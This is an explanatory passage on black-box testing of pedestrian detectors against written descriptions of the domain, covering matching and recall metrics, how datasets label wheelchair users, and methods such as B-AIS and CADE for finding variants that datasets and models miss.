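# Black-box tests of object detectors against a description of the domain: finding the kinds of pedestrian a model misses

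## What does it mean for a detector to miss a variant of a concept?

An object detector is a machine-learning model that takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a label, such as "car" or "pedestrian", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Self-driving cars and driver-assistance systems use detectors to find the people and vehicles around them. A detector learns its categories from examples, without anyone writing a definition of a pedestrian into the program. People draw and label boxes on many thousands of images, and training adjusts the model until its boxes match theirs.

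Developers therefore cannot look up which kinds of pedestrian a detector recognises. They run it on images kept out of training and report an average score, which can be high even if the detector regularly fails on one kind of person. In *B-AIS*, Barzamini and Rahimi (2022) ask whether a car's detector recognises a pedestrian in a Halloween costume, and whether it mistakes a pedestrian in a wheelchair for one on a bicycle because both have wheels. To answer such questions, their B-AIS framework checks a dataset and a trained model against a verbal description of the domain.

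### From boxes to scores

Scoring a detector starts with matching. Annotators have drawn boxes around the real objects in each test image, and the evaluation has to decide which of the detector's boxes agree with theirs. The usual yardstick is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area of overlap of the two boxes / area of their union

Intersection over union (IoU) is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not overlap. *Robustness Analysis of Pedestrian Detectors for Surveillance* (2018) follows a common rule for pedestrian benchmarks. A predicted box matches a labelled one if their IoU exceeds 0.5, each labelled box can match at most one prediction, and every unmatched box, predicted or labelled, counts as an error.

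Suppose annotators drew a box 40 pixels wide and 100 high. A predicted box of the same size, 10 pixels too far to the left, shares 3,000 pixels of a combined 5,000, so its IoU is 0.6 and it matches. If the predicted box is 20 pixels too far to the left, it shares 2,000 pixels of a combined 6,000, so its IoU is 0.33 and it doesn't match. The evaluation then counts two errors, a false positive for the predicted box and a false negative for the unmatched pedestrian.

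Most other measures come from counting true positives (TP, the matches), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN). If an image has four pedestrians and the detector returns five boxes, three of them matches, then TP = 3, FP = 2 and FN = 1.

| Measure | Formula | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision (P): share of predicted boxes that are right | TP / (TP + FP) | 60% |
| Recall (R): share of real objects that the detector finds | TP / (TP + FN) | 75% |
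| Miss rate: share of real objects that it does not find | FN / (TP + FN) | 25% |
| F1: precision and recall with equal weight | 2PR / (P + R) | 67% |
| F2: the same, with more weight on recall | 5PR / (4P + R) | 71% |

F2 gives more weight to recall than to precision, while F1 weights them equally. With precision at 80% and recall at 100%, F1 is 89% and F2 is 95%. If the two figures are swapped, F1 stays the same and F2 falls to 83%. Barzamini and Rahimi report 80% precision and 100% recall for one of their pedestrian experiments, and they prefer F2 because they would rather raise a false alarm than overlook a gap. Their F2 scores the test rather than the detector's boxes, so a false negative is a variant that really was missing and that their process failed to flag.

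All of these numbers depend on a confidence threshold, the score below which the evaluation ignores a box. Lower it and recall can only rise or stay level, usually at the price of more false positives. Two summaries therefore cover many thresholds at once. Average precision (AP) is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over all classes. *Illicit item detection in X-ray images for security applications* (2023) writes them in the standard form:

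AP = ∫ p(r) dr, for r from 0 to 1

mAP = (1/N) Σ APᵢ, over N classes

Work on pedestrians often reports the log-average miss rate instead. As *Cascaded information enhancement and cross-modal attention feature fusion for multispectral pedestrian detection* (2023) sets it out, one plots miss rate against false positives per image, reads off the miss rates m₁ to m₉ at nine points between 0.01 and 1 false positive per image, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, and takes their geometric mean:

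MR = exp[(1/9) Σ ln mᵢ]

Recall and miss rate matter most for the question of variants because a tester can compute them for each variant separately. Each missed pedestrian either was or was not in a wheelchair, so a tester can compute recall for wheelchair users alone. A false positive on a lamp post belongs to neither group, so precision can't be split in the same way. Recall for each group also depends on the confidence threshold. If a detector gives most people on foot a confidence of 0.9 and most wheelchair users 0.3, it finds most of both groups at a threshold of 0.25 but misses most wheelchair users at 0.5.

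### Where the concept ends

In this field, a concept is a category the detector must recognise, such as pedestrian. A variant is a recognisable kind of instance of that category, such as a pedestrian in a wheelchair, a child or a person in a costume. Attributes are the describable properties that define a variant, such as clothing, posture and lighting. *CAR* (2021), a scheme for adding attributes to the street scenes of the Cityscapes dataset, lists eight for pedestrians. Three are age (adult or child), type (police officer, construction worker or neither) and activity (one of six). The other five are yes-or-no entries: using a vehicle (which includes a wheelchair), pushing or dragging something, carrying something, impaired hearing (which includes wearing headphones) and blindness. These attributes allow 1,152 combinations, including implausible ones such as a child police officer. In practice,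 a variant specifies one or two attributes and leaves the rest open.

Who counts as a pedestrian is partly a matter of choice. WordNet, a lexical database of English, defines a pedestrian as a "person who travels by foot". Barzamini and Rahimi object that this definition excludes people who ride a bike, roller-skate or use a wheelchair, and that it omits clothing and posture. The people who build driving datasets also disagree about the definition.

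In *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016), "person" covers humans who would primarily rely on their legs to move, and "rider" covers anyone who relies on a device, such as a bicycle, horse, skateboard or wheelchair. *InfraParis* (2023) adopts much the same split but provides detection boxes only for "person", so its wheelchair users have none. Waymo's labelling rules, reproduced in *InsightSeg* (Vats, Rathee and Davis, 2026), count people on kick scooters, Segways and skateboards as pedestrians and people on bicycles as cyclists. A skateboarder is thus a pedestrian in Waymo's data and a rider in Cityscapes. The Waymo list does not name wheelchairs, so an annotator has to decide whether its "etc." covers them.

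A person standing next to a bicycle can be labeled differently in different datasets. Cityscapes annotators label them "person" if both legs are on the same side of the bicycle. In *SemanticKITTI* (2019), a dataset of laser scans, anyone within arm's reach of a bicycle is labeled "bicyclist", because a single scan has too few points to separate a rider from the vehicle.

Other datasets label wheelchairs, but in incompatible ways. *nuScenes* (2019) has annotations for 23 classes, which its detection task reduces to ten by merging similar classes and dropping those with fewer than 10,000 annotations. Adults, children, construction workers and police officers all became "pedestrian", while wheelchairs, strollers and personal mobility devices became "void". A pedestrian score on that benchmark therefore doesn't measure how well a detector finds wheelchair users. In the companion dataset nuImages,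 wheelchair is an attribute alongside adult and child, according to *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023). *SearchAD* (2026) has a separate wheelchair class under the heading "Rideable", and the box includes any occupant.

*PMMA* (2026), a dataset of people with mobility aids, goes furthest by making the variants classes. Five of its nine pedestrian categories concern wheelchairs: a person alone in one, a person pushing an empty one, a pusher and occupant as a group, the pusher in such a group, and the occupant in such a group.

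These conventions determine what counts as a miss. If a detector trained on Cityscapes labels returns "rider" for a man in a wheelchair, it has followed its training labels, but a tester who expects "pedestrian" will mark it wrong. Box conventions can also produce a miss. If the annotator's box covers the person and the chair, at 80 by 110 pixels, and the detector's box covers only the upper body, at 50 by 70, the IoU is 0.40 and the evaluation records a miss even though the detector located the person. The tester therefore has to settle the rules first, including whether a "rider" box counts as a detection. Barzamini and Rahimi use the broad definition, which counts wheelchair users as pedestrians. That seems the right default for a vehicle that must not hit anybody, although it makes some detectors look worse than they would under the labels they were trained on.

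### An average that hides a failure

Suppose a test set contains 10,000 pedestrians, 50 of whom use wheelchairs. The detector finds 98% of the pedestrians who don't use wheelchairs and 20% of those who do.

| Slice of the test set | Pedestrians | Found | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wheelchair | 9,950 | 9,751 | 98.0% |
| Wheelchair | 50 | 10 | 20.0% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,761 | 97.6% |

A slice is the part of a test set that shares given attribute values. Overall recall is the average of the slices' recalls, weighted by each slice's share of the objects: 0.995 × 0.98 + 0.005 × 0.20 = 0.976. The wheelchair slice has a weight of only 0.005, so its recall can change the overall figure by at most half a percentage point, from 97.5% if the detector finds none of the 50 wheelchair users to 98.0% if it finds them all. A buyer who compares overall recall will choose this detector over a rival that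 finds 97.5% of every group, even though this one misses 80% of wheelchair users. Wheelchair users are 0.5% of the pedestrians but account for 40 of the 239 misses, about one in six.

Mean average precision does not reveal that a detector misses wheelchair users, because it averages over classes and they are only part of one class. When a weak group has its own class, the per-class results show the weakness. The nuScenes paper reports a mean average precision (AP) of 30.5% for PointPillars, a detector that works from laser scans, with 68.4% for cars, 59.7% for pedestrians and 1.1% for bicycles. (nuScenes matches boxes by distance instead of overlap, but the averaging is the same.) A low score for a group is a reason to check which objects are in it. When the nuScenes evaluation kept only boxes on roads and sidewalks, bicycle AP rose to 30%, probably because bicycles elsewhere tend to be parked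 and partly hidden.

One missed wheelchair user is little evidence that the detector misses the variant, because it also misses 2% of other pedestrians. Barzamini and Rahimi suggest a majority rule: if the model fails on most images of a variant, its training on that variant was probably insufficient. The detector in the example fails by that rule. A detector that found 60% of wheelchair users would pass, even though it would miss them at twenty times the rate of other pedestrians. A fixed minimum recall for every variant, or a limit on how far a variant's recall can be from the overall figure, would catch that case. Choosing a rule and its threshold requires a judgement about acceptable risk, which can't be made from metrics alone.

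### Testing from the outside

A black-box test uses only a model's inputs and outputs, which for an object detector are images and predicted boxes. A white-box test measures what happens inside the network, for instance the share of its neurons that a set of test images activates. ISO/IEC's *Guidelines on the testing of AI-based systems* (2020) covers both. Its black-box methods include metamorphic testing, where the tester alters an input in a way that should leave the answer unchanged, such as changing a pedestrian's coat from grey to red.

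According to the guidelines, the main difficulty in testing AI systems is the test oracle problem, which is that testers struggle to say what the right output would have been. Testing by variant eases this problem because, once the tester has defined the concept, the detector should draw a pedestrian box around every pedestrian in a wheelchair.

Developers can use either kind of test. A regulator, an independent laboratory or a company that buys a detector will often have only the finished product, because suppliers tend to guard a network's weights and code. Black-box tests also suited Barzamini and Rahimi because they wanted to know which variants a model recognises, and its final predictions are enough for that. Explaining how the model reaches those predictions is a different research problem.

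### Three comparisons

Testing by variant starts from a semantic specification, a written account of the variants and attributes that a concept covers in a given domain. A tester can check a dataset against the specification to find dataset gaps, which are variants that are missing from the data or too rare in it. For example, several widely used pedestrian datasets lack wheelchair users. A tester can also check the detector against the specification by showing it images of each variant and counting the misses. A variant that the detector does not reliably detect is a model gap, regardless of what the data contain.

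B-AIS makes both comparisons separately because, as Barzamini and Rahimi point out, a complete dataset does not guarantee a complete model. A network may be trained on many images of wheelchairs and still tend to predict "bicycle" whenever wheels appear. The remaining comparison, between the dataset's gaps and the model's, helps in choosing a remedy.

| | Detector finds the variant | Detector misses the variant |
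|---|---|---|
| **Variant present in the data** | No gap | Suspect the training: rebalance the data, or change the model |
| **Variant absent from the data** | The detector generalised from other variants | Suspect the data: collect images of the variant and retrain |

The cells show only possible causes, since a detector may also miss a variant because its instances are small, dark or half hidden. Comparing the training images with the specification or the model requires those images, which a supplier may withhold along with the weights. A tester who has only the detector can still compare it with the specification, and can establish that it misses wheelchair users but not why.

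## How can a tester write down what counts as a pedestrian?

A tester has to list the variants of a concept before checking a dataset or detector for missing ones. For some concepts, much of the information is already written down. Barzamini and Rahimi's *CADE* (2022) gives the example of a pacemaker, whose developers can draw on user manuals, implantation instructions and hazard documents. Pedestrians have no such documents. WordNet has a one-line definition, which leaves out wheelchair users, and the near-synonyms "walker" and "footer".

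Rewording the definition doesn't help much. "A person on the road who is not in a vehicle" includes wheelchair users only if a wheelchair isn't a vehicle, and it excludes someone waiting on the pavement. "Any person outside a car" also includes motorcyclists. Pedestrians vary in too many ways (clothing, size, posture, equipment) for one sentence to include them all and exclude everything else. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, note that people turn to machine learning because they can't write clear requirements for such tasks.

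A tester needs a list of the kinds of photograph to look for, and even an incomplete list is useful. Most people can tell whether a photograph contains a pedestrian, so a full definition is unnecessary. Researchers have made these lists by mining text and images and by asking experts, and some now ask language models. Others have used human eyesight as the standard instead of a list.

### Words that appear near "pedestrian"

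In *Improving Generalizability of ML-enabled Software through Domain Specification*, Barzamini, Rahimi and colleagues (2022) began by collecting the terms that often appear within four words of "pedestrian" in Google Books, which holds about 189 billion words of American and British English. This gave 1,329 terms, which they reduced to 265.

To remove the less relevant terms, they used Word2vec, a method that assigns each word a list of numbers (a vector) so that words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. The closeness of two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors u and v:

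cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The team computed each term's cosine with "pedestrian" using vectors from Wikipedia and again using vectors from Google News, and kept the top quarter of the scores from each source. The cut-offs were 0.3258 for Wikipedia and 0.2137 for Google News, which left 135 terms. That count is oddly high, because a quarter of 265 is about 66, so the two top quarters would need to have almost no terms in common. The terms kept included "bicyclist" (0.616), "wheelchair" (0.513), "blind" (0.449) and "jaywalking" (0.416), along with "driver", "collision" and "accident", which at best describe a pedestrian's circumstances.

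Next, the team turned the terms into triples, which are statements with a subject, a predicate and an object. The subject is always "pedestrian" and the object is the mined term. At first they took the predicate from the verbs in sentences that contained both words, but most pairs had too many. For "freeway" they got fourteen, including "killed", "closed", "filmed" and "backed". They then fell back on three predicates, chosen by part of speech:

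- A noun gives "pedestrian has-a wheelchair".
- An adjective gives "pedestrian is-a handicapped".
- A verb gives "pedestrian does jaywalking".

The result was 42 has-a triples, 11 does triples and 4 is-a triples. The team dropped the remaining terms, such as adverbs and prepositions. The team acknowledges that some of the 57 triples are wrong. "Motorist" and "bicyclist" are nouns, so the rule produces "pedestrian has-a motorist". The part-of-speech tagger also mistook "parking" for a verb. One person could correct the list in a few minutes, but this has to be done before the list is used in an automatic test.

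Books also leave out facts that seem too obvious to write down, such as that pedestrians wear trousers. The team therefore extracted relations from 52,010 images in five datasets. Three are driving datasets, and the other two also show people in parks and restaurants. A detector trained on Visual Genome, a collection of about 108,000 images with detailed descriptions, labeled the objects in each image. Another model linked them into a scene graph, with objects as nodes and relations as arrows. For example, a street photograph of a woman yields triples such as woman-wearing-shorts, woman-carrying-purse and woman-walking on-street.

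The models found 1,083,060 relations. The team kept 469,709 of the more confident ones that involved a person, though the threshold was low and the average confidence score was 0.15. In these triples, people carry umbrellas and surfboards, walk on snow and railway tracks, and ride horses, skateboards and motorcycles. Other triples list heads, legs and noses, which doesn't help in choosing test images. Images can add only things that the cameras captured and the labelling model has a word for. For example, if no one in the five datasets uses crutches, the images will yield no triple about crutches.

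To check the triples, the team trained six classifiers to tell words associated with "pedestrian" from random words. The training words came from dictionaries and from ConceptNet, a public graph of relations between words. The test set mixed the mined terms with an equal number of random ones. On average, the classifiers accepted 72% of the mined terms (a recall of 0.72), with a precision of 0.75. Five of the six had a recall between 0.74 and 0.77, while the Naive Bayes classifier had 0.54. The printed F2 scores don't match the precision and recall. For two classifiers, precision and recall are both 0.77, so F2 should also be 0.77, but the table lists 0.64.

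This is weak support for the triples. The classifiers test whether a word is related to "pedestrian", so they accept "collision". They don't check the predicate, so they also accept "pedestrian has-a motorist". The team reviewed the rejected terms and found that some were correct, so the 72% isn't a clean measure of accuracy either. Checking the terms in a list also can't show which terms are missing.

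### From words to topics

For CADE, Barzamini and Rahimi went from single words to topics, which are clusters of related terms that can each stand for a variant. Their B-AIS framework reuses the result. The process has six steps:

1. **Collect terms.** They searched Google's word counts and two online tools for related words, RelatedWords and OneLook. They found 412 terms for "pedestrian", and 358 were left after they reduced each word to its dictionary form.
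2. **Fetch documents.** They looked up each term in Britannica and Wikipedia. They also asked Google "What is" followed by the term and kept the first 100 links. This produced 51,963 documents with an average length of 52 lines.
3. **Embed the sentences.** A neural network, which they retrained on these documents, turned each sentence into a vector so that sentences with similar meanings lie close together.
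4. **Cluster.** An algorithm called UMAP reduced the number of dimensions, and another called HDBSCAN grouped vectors that lie densely together. HDBSCAN decides for itself how many clusters there are, and it found 843.
5. **Find the typical words.** A score called class-based TF-IDF picked out the words that set each cluster apart.
6. **Merge and name.** The software merged clusters whose similarity exceeded 0.915, which left 452 topics in a tree. Barzamini and Rahimi then wrote 15 headings over branches of the tree by hand.

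Ordinary TF-IDF (term frequency-inverse document frequency) gives a word a high score if it is frequent in one document and rare in the others. The class-based version treats a whole cluster as one document. CADE relies on BERTopic, an open-source tool by Maarten Grootendorst, whose standard formula is

W(t, c) = tf(t, c) × log(1 + A / f(t))

Here tf(t, c) is the number of times word t occurs in cluster c, f(t) is its count over all clusters, and A is the average number of words per cluster. Suppose A is 1,000. If "wheelchair" occurs 20 times in a cluster and 25 times overall, it scores 20 × ln(41), or about 74. If "walk" occurs 30 times in the cluster but 2,000 times overall, it scores about 12. "The", with 60 occurrences in the cluster and 25,000 overall, scores about 2. "Wheelchair" has the highest score, so it represents the cluster even though it is the least frequent of the three.

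A high score means that a word is distinctive of its cluster, but the cluster may have nothing to do with kinds of pedestrian. The table below sorts the 15 headings by what they describe, with some of the sample terms from the B-AIS paper.

| What the headings describe | Headings and sample terms |
|---|---|
| Kinds of pedestrian | Costumes (disney, snoopy, mickey); walking disabilities (wheelchair, leg, ataxia); children (infant, stroller); careless pedestrians (jaywalking, magazine, random); campers (hikers, trail) |
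| Possibly a kind of pedestrian | Racial protest (constable, arrest, police) |
| Places and transport | Transportation modes (passenger, subway); trains (railway, station); road types, twice (alley, footpath; freeway, turnpike); background (building, wall) |
| Events, equipment and technology | Accidents (speed, fine, offense); safety (guardrail, bumper); car technology faults (brake, v2x); challenges for automatic detection (pixel, ocr, statue) |

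Only five of the 15 headings clearly name a kind of pedestrian. The headings about places can still be useful as attributes of a scene, since a person on a bridleway may look different from a person on a city street. But a picture of a turnpike or a guardrail may not contain a pedestrian, so a tester can't expect a detector to detect one. The same problem affects the five topics that CADE ranks closest to "pedestrian", which are walking areas, walkability, traffic, victim and parking.

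Some of the useful headings come from word clusters that are about something else. Barzamini and Rahimi interpreted a cluster containing "stochastic", "walk", "step", "Brownian", "Markov", "diffusion" and "random" as randomly walking pedestrians. These are terms from probability theory, where a random walk is a process that moves by chance steps. The cluster presumably came from documents about "walk" that had nothing to do with people. They interpreted a neighbouring cluster, with "book", "magazine", "Pulitzer", "novel" and "reading", as pedestrians who read while they walk, although the words fit articles about literature at least as well.

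The pipeline put a cluster containing "Linux", "driver", "umdf" and "kmdf" under car communication systems. The last two stand for User-Mode and Kernel-Mode Driver Framework, which are tools for writing device drivers (software that lets a computer use its hardware). The error comes from mixing up two senses of "driver".

Such errors affect later results, because CADE then counts the branch with the random walkers among those that three driving datasets lack. A person who read the documents in a cluster would catch most of these errors. Barzamini and Rahimi named the clusters from their top words, which took less than five minutes for pedestrians and cars together. An hour of reading the source documents would probably have improved the list more than any tuning of the clustering.

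Five computer science PhD students who were not involved in the research judged the topics in a multiple-choice survey. Each question gave a topic and its top ten words, and the students marked the words they found relevant to the topic. Agreement averaged 72% for pedestrian topics and 78% for car topics.

The survey measures whether the words in a cluster fit its name. "Freeway", "interstate" and "turnpike" all fit "road types", so that topic can get a perfect score without describing any pedestrian. The students saw only the topics the pipeline had found, so the survey can't show whether any are missing. With five raters from one field, 72% is a rough figure even for relevance.

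### Lists that experts write

Experts can instead write the list directly, often as an ontology, a formal structure of a domain's categories and the relations between them. *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies* (Vonderhaar, Elvira and colleagues, 2024) proposes two ontologies for emergency road vehicles, one describing the domain and the other image quality. The training images are compared with both. A dataset fails if it covers only some of the domain's characteristics and passes if it has enough instances of each variation, though how many are enough still has to be decided.

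For pedestrians, the closest equivalents are the label lists of specialised datasets. *PMMA* has nine hand-defined categories and more than 28,000 images, and was created because few public datasets distinguish people with mobility aids from other pedestrians. *Open-Attribute Person Retrieval* (2025), which is about finding a particular person in a collection of images, has a longer list, with 26 attributes for training and 39 others held back for evaluation. Its mobility entries are motorcycle, bicycle, scooter, cart, stroller, wheelchair, cane and crutches.

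Every item on that list can be seen in a photograph. CADE's branch on walking disabilities also includes "wheelchair", but one of its clusters consists of "ataxia", "diplegia", "palsy", "cerebellum" and similar words. A tester can photograph someone on crutches, but a photograph seldom shows ataxia, which is a loss of coordination, and there is no obvious way to show a pedestrian's cerebellum. Written lists are biased by the purpose they were made for. That list includes people who hold a weapon or climb a fence because its makers drew on surveillance footage. A tester of driving systems would rather have roller skates, umbrellas and high-visibility jackets.

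The car industry also has a way to describe the conditions around the pedestrian. An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a driving system is meant to work, such as road types, weather and time of day. The international standard ISO 34503 gives a taxonomy of these conditions, with branches for scenery (junctions, lanes, road surface) and environmental conditions (wind, rain, fog). *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) uses this taxonomy in a machine-readable format, partly so that a program can generate test cases from a domain and check whether a driving scenario stays within it.

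Testers commonly derive tests from such structures with the classification tree method. The tester divides the input into aspects, such as weather and road type, divides each aspect into classes, such as dry, rain and snow, and picks test cases that cover the classes. According to *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), the car industry uses the method extensively, but operational design domains are too complex for trees and need more general structures. The paper also acknowledges that nobody can enumerate every conceivable driving situation. A tester can use the scenery and weather branches of a domain taxonomy to decide to photograph wheelchair users at junctions and in fog, but has to get the idea of including wheelchair users from somewhere else.

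Formal languages make one part of a specification exact, the positions of the boxes. *Specification Based Testing of Object Detection for Automated Driving Systems via BBSL* (Tanaka, Aoki and colleagues, 2023) uses the Bounding Box Specification Language, which treats a box as a pair of intervals, one horizontal and one vertical, and defines relations between intervals, such as "overlaps" and "is less than". In one of the paper's specifications, the stopping distance is also an interval in the image. The car should stop if the vertical interval of the vehicle ahead overlaps the stopping distance or lies below it, and should not stop if the vehicle's interval lies above it. A detector passes on an image if its box leads to the same decision as the annotators' box.

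This test can disagree with IoU. Suppose the stopping distance covers the lowest 200 pixels of the image. The annotators' box for a vehicle runs from 180 to 300 pixels above the bottom edge, so the car using the detector should stop. The detector's box is equally wide but runs from 210 to 300. Its IoU is 90/120, or 0.75, which passes the usual threshold of 0.5. But this box lies entirely above the region covered by the stopping distance, so the car would not stop, and the detector fails the test.

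However, the language relies on existing labels. Its example specification applies only if a vehicle exists, and the annotators decide whether one does. Similarly, a tester can use the language to specify exactly how near a pedestrian's box must be before the car stops, but the annotators decide who gets a box.

### Human sight as the standard

Another approach requires a detector to do as well as people do, so the tester doesn't have to describe the concept. Boyue Caroline Hu, Mona Rahimi and others proposed in 2020 to base the requirements for machine perception on human performance, and Hu and colleagues developed a full method two years later. Their rule is that if a change to an image doesn't affect a person's decision, it shouldn't affect the model's.

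To apply the rule, they needed a measure of how much an image has changed. Their measure, Δv, is 0 if people can't see the change or if the change improves the image. Otherwise

Δv = 1 − VIF

where VIF (visual information fidelity) is an established score that estimates how much of the original's visual information survives. They then showed images to about 2,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants saw each image for 0.2 seconds and said whether it contained a car. Some images were originals, and others had one of eight changes, such as frost, blur, noise or altered brightness.

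For each change, the team looked for the point at which human performance dropped significantly. With frost, people's accuracy held up to a Δv of 0.84, and their answers stayed consistent up to 0.91. The team turned these thresholds into two requirements. Within the first range, the model must be at least as accurate on frosted images as on the originals. Within the second, its answers must stay as consistent as they do under minimal changes. A tester can check this second requirement without labels.

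Hu and colleagues add 1.645 standard deviations to a model's estimated loss of accuracy, for 95% confidence, and the model passes the check only if the total is zero or less. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, lost an estimated 0.45 percentage points under noise, with a standard deviation of 0.61 points, so its total is 1.45 points and it fails. A model whose measured accuracy didn't change would also fail, because the added margin is positive. A requirement that allowed a small loss would make more sense.

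The thresholds depend on the kind of image. For frost, the threshold was 0.84 on photographs from ImageNet and 0.61 on the much smaller images of CIFAR-10, so a tester of pedestrian detectors would have to repeat the experiment on road scenes. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, later extended the approach to 14 kinds of image corruption, each ranging from the original image to complete distortion. They found a larger gap in robustness between networks and people than earlier benchmarks had shown.

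These experiments cover only damage to an existing image, such as frost, which can't change a person on foot into a person in a wheelchair. A tester could still use the same principle to settle who counts as a pedestrian, by showing viewers photographs of each variant for 0.2 seconds and requiring the detector to find every variant they recognise as a person. That would decide arguable cases, such as somebody in a Snoopy costume or lying in the road, with data instead of a definition. The tester would still need a list of variants to start from, and photographs of each.

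Instead of using human performance as the standard, *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) derives the required detection rate for a sign detector from a safety analysis of the whole system. This method sets how often a detector must succeed on each image, but the tester still has to decide which kinds of sign or pedestrian the images should show.

### Asking a language model

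A tester today might ask a large language model to list the kinds of pedestrian a car may meet. Research from 2026 on similar tasks has concentrated on how to grade the answers. In *Specific Domain Ontology Construction Using Large Language Models* (2026), specialists used a questionnaire to assess ten ontologies from each model. One criterion was coverage, meaning whether the sub-concepts listed under a concept are sufficient to explain it. The classifier check and the student survey did not measure coverage for pedestrians.

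*How Well Do LLMs Generate Taxonomies in the SE Domain?* (2026) uses taxonomies built by hand by software engineering researchers as its baseline. The search for them began with 9,456 papers, and limiting it to five leading venues left 131 candidates. The search favored papers from January 2024 to October 2025 because a language model could reproduce older taxonomies that may have been in its training data.

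That problem would be worse for pedestrians, because published lists of pedestrian attributes have been online for years and a language model that reproduces one may only have memorized it. A language model would probably still produce a better list than the mining pipelines. It can use context to exclude Brownian motion from the ways of crossing a street, and it can follow an instruction to name only things that a camera can see. It is less clear whether it would name more of the rare variants, because they are also rare in its training text. It also gives no record of its sources, whereas CADE used a known set of 51,963 documents. A sensible tester would treat the model's list as a draft and compare it with lists from other sources.

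### Complete relative to what?

Barzamini and colleagues think it impossible to prove that a list covers every potential pedestrian in every context, so they claim only relative completeness for their specification. They counted the specifications found in only one of the five image datasets. Caltech had 6, CityPersons 9, WiderPerson 43, EuroCity Persons 231 and CrowdHuman 250.

These counts show that no single dataset covers everything the others do, but they are weaker evidence about the list itself. The two datasets with the highest counts are also the ones in which the models detected the most objects and relations overall, and some of the unique relations may be errors of the scene-graph model. The comparison also leaves out any variant that appears in none of the five datasets and seldom in books.

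The same limit applies to B-AIS. In their B-AIS paper, Barzamini and Rahimi do not examine whether the topic list is complete, although they note that the missing variants a test can reveal depend on it. Their 100% recall on the pedestrian dataset therefore means that the test flagged every gap their reference data showed among the 15 headings. Missing a kind of pedestrian outside those headings could not lower the figure.

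Tanaka and colleagues call a formal specification exhaustive if every image that meets its precondition falls under at least one case. Their stopping rule is exhaustive because an interval must lie below another, overlap it or lie above it. Adding "other" makes a list of pedestrians exhaustive too. "No mobility aid, wheelchair, cane, other" covers everybody, but a tester can't tell from "other" what to photograph, so the list also needs categories specific enough to help the tester decide which images to collect.

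Checking completeness against an independent checklist is more informative. Hu and colleagues chose their image changes using CV-HAZOP, a catalogue of 1,470 ways computer vision can go wrong, and kept the 954 entries that a change to a single image could represent. Of 50 available transformations, 45 corresponded to a hazard, and 31 of those could vary continuously. The team then took one transformation per catalogue entry, which left eight. These eight are far from complete, but a reader can see what the team excluded at each step and why. A similar catalogue of pedestrians could draw on accident records, sales of mobility equipment or complaints from people whom cars have failed to detect.

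Since no list of pedestrians will be complete, the tester should also decide how to treat someone who isn't on it. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* distinguishes permissive domain definitions, which include everything they don't explicitly exclude, from restrictive ones, which include only what they name. The paper sets permissive definitions aside. A restrictive definition is reasonable for roads and weather, because a car can refuse to drive in snow if snow isn't on the list. For pedestrians, it would allow a detector to ignore a wheelchair user because nobody wrote down "wheelchair", and people will cross the street whether or not they are on the list. A specification of pedestrians should therefore be permissive, and its list should show which variants the tester has checked.

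A tester can also estimate how many variants are missing. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both, and the same arithmetic works on lists. Suppose a mined list has 40 sound variants, an expert's list has 30, and 20 are on both. If the two lists are independent, the total is about 40 × 30 / 20 = 60 variants. Together the lists contain 50, so about ten are missing. The CAIN and CADE studies (the sources of the triples and the topics) made no such estimate. An estimate made this way would probably be too low, because an expert and a book corpus tend to overlook the same people.

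## How can a tester find variants missing from a dataset?

A tester with a list of variants can check a dataset for each one. If annotators labeled the variants, the tester can simply count the labels. According to *PMMA*, however, most driving datasets use a single label for all pedestrians, with or without mobility aids. Searching those labels for "wheelchair" finds nothing, even if the images show wheelchair users.

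This makes even the best-known gap, the absence of wheelchair users, hard to confirm. In CADE, Barzamini and Rahimi cite an earlier inspection that found no wheelchair users in one commonly used pedestrian dataset. In B-AIS, they cite the same work as finding this gap in several datasets. Neither paper names the datasets. The source is a position paper by Rahimi, Guo and colleagues (2019), *Toward requirements specification for machine-learned components*, which proposes comparing data and models with an agreed description of concepts such as pedestrian.

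Other papers support the claim better. Mohr, Kirillova and colleagues (2022) report in *A Comprehensive Crossroad Camera Dataset of Mobility Aid Users* that mobility aid users are rare to entirely absent in commonly available detection datasets, and they filmed a campus crossroad to collect images of them. Specialised datasets already existed, but *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) notes that one of the main ones, with over 17,000 images, covers only indoor places such as hospitals. These findings give good reason to suspect that driving datasets contain too few mobility aid users. To check a particular dataset, a tester needs a method that works on the images without relying on the labels.

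### From images to a list of gaps

The B-AIS procedure for datasets has three steps:

1. **Translate.** A translator model turns each image into words. The output may be a list of objects, a caption or a set of relations such as "woman carrying purse".
2. **Compare.** A language model turns those words into a vector and does the same for the words that describe each variant. The cosine of the two vectors is the similarity score.
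3. **Flag.** For each variant, the tester summarises the scores of the best-matching images and flags the variant if the result is below a threshold.

Suppose one photograph in a dataset shows a man in a wheelchair, and its description has a similarity of 0.72 to the wheelchair variant. The next nine images score 0.30 each. A tester who uses the maximum score concludes that the variant is present, but one who averages the ten scores gets 0.34 and, with a threshold of 0.47, flags it as a gap. Both answers are defensible, because a dataset gap can mean that a variant is absent or that it is too rare to learn from. The tester has to decide beforehand which of the two to look for.

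Comparing by similarity can match "handicapped" in the specification with "wheelchair" in a description, which a search for exact words would miss. But it can't correct translation errors. If the translator labels the wheelchair "bicycle", the tester reports a gap that doesn't exist. Barzamini and Rahimi warn of this and recommend that testers in safety-critical domains first train a detector for the features that matter most. They did not train one in either of their experiments.

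### Three driving datasets without hatchbacks

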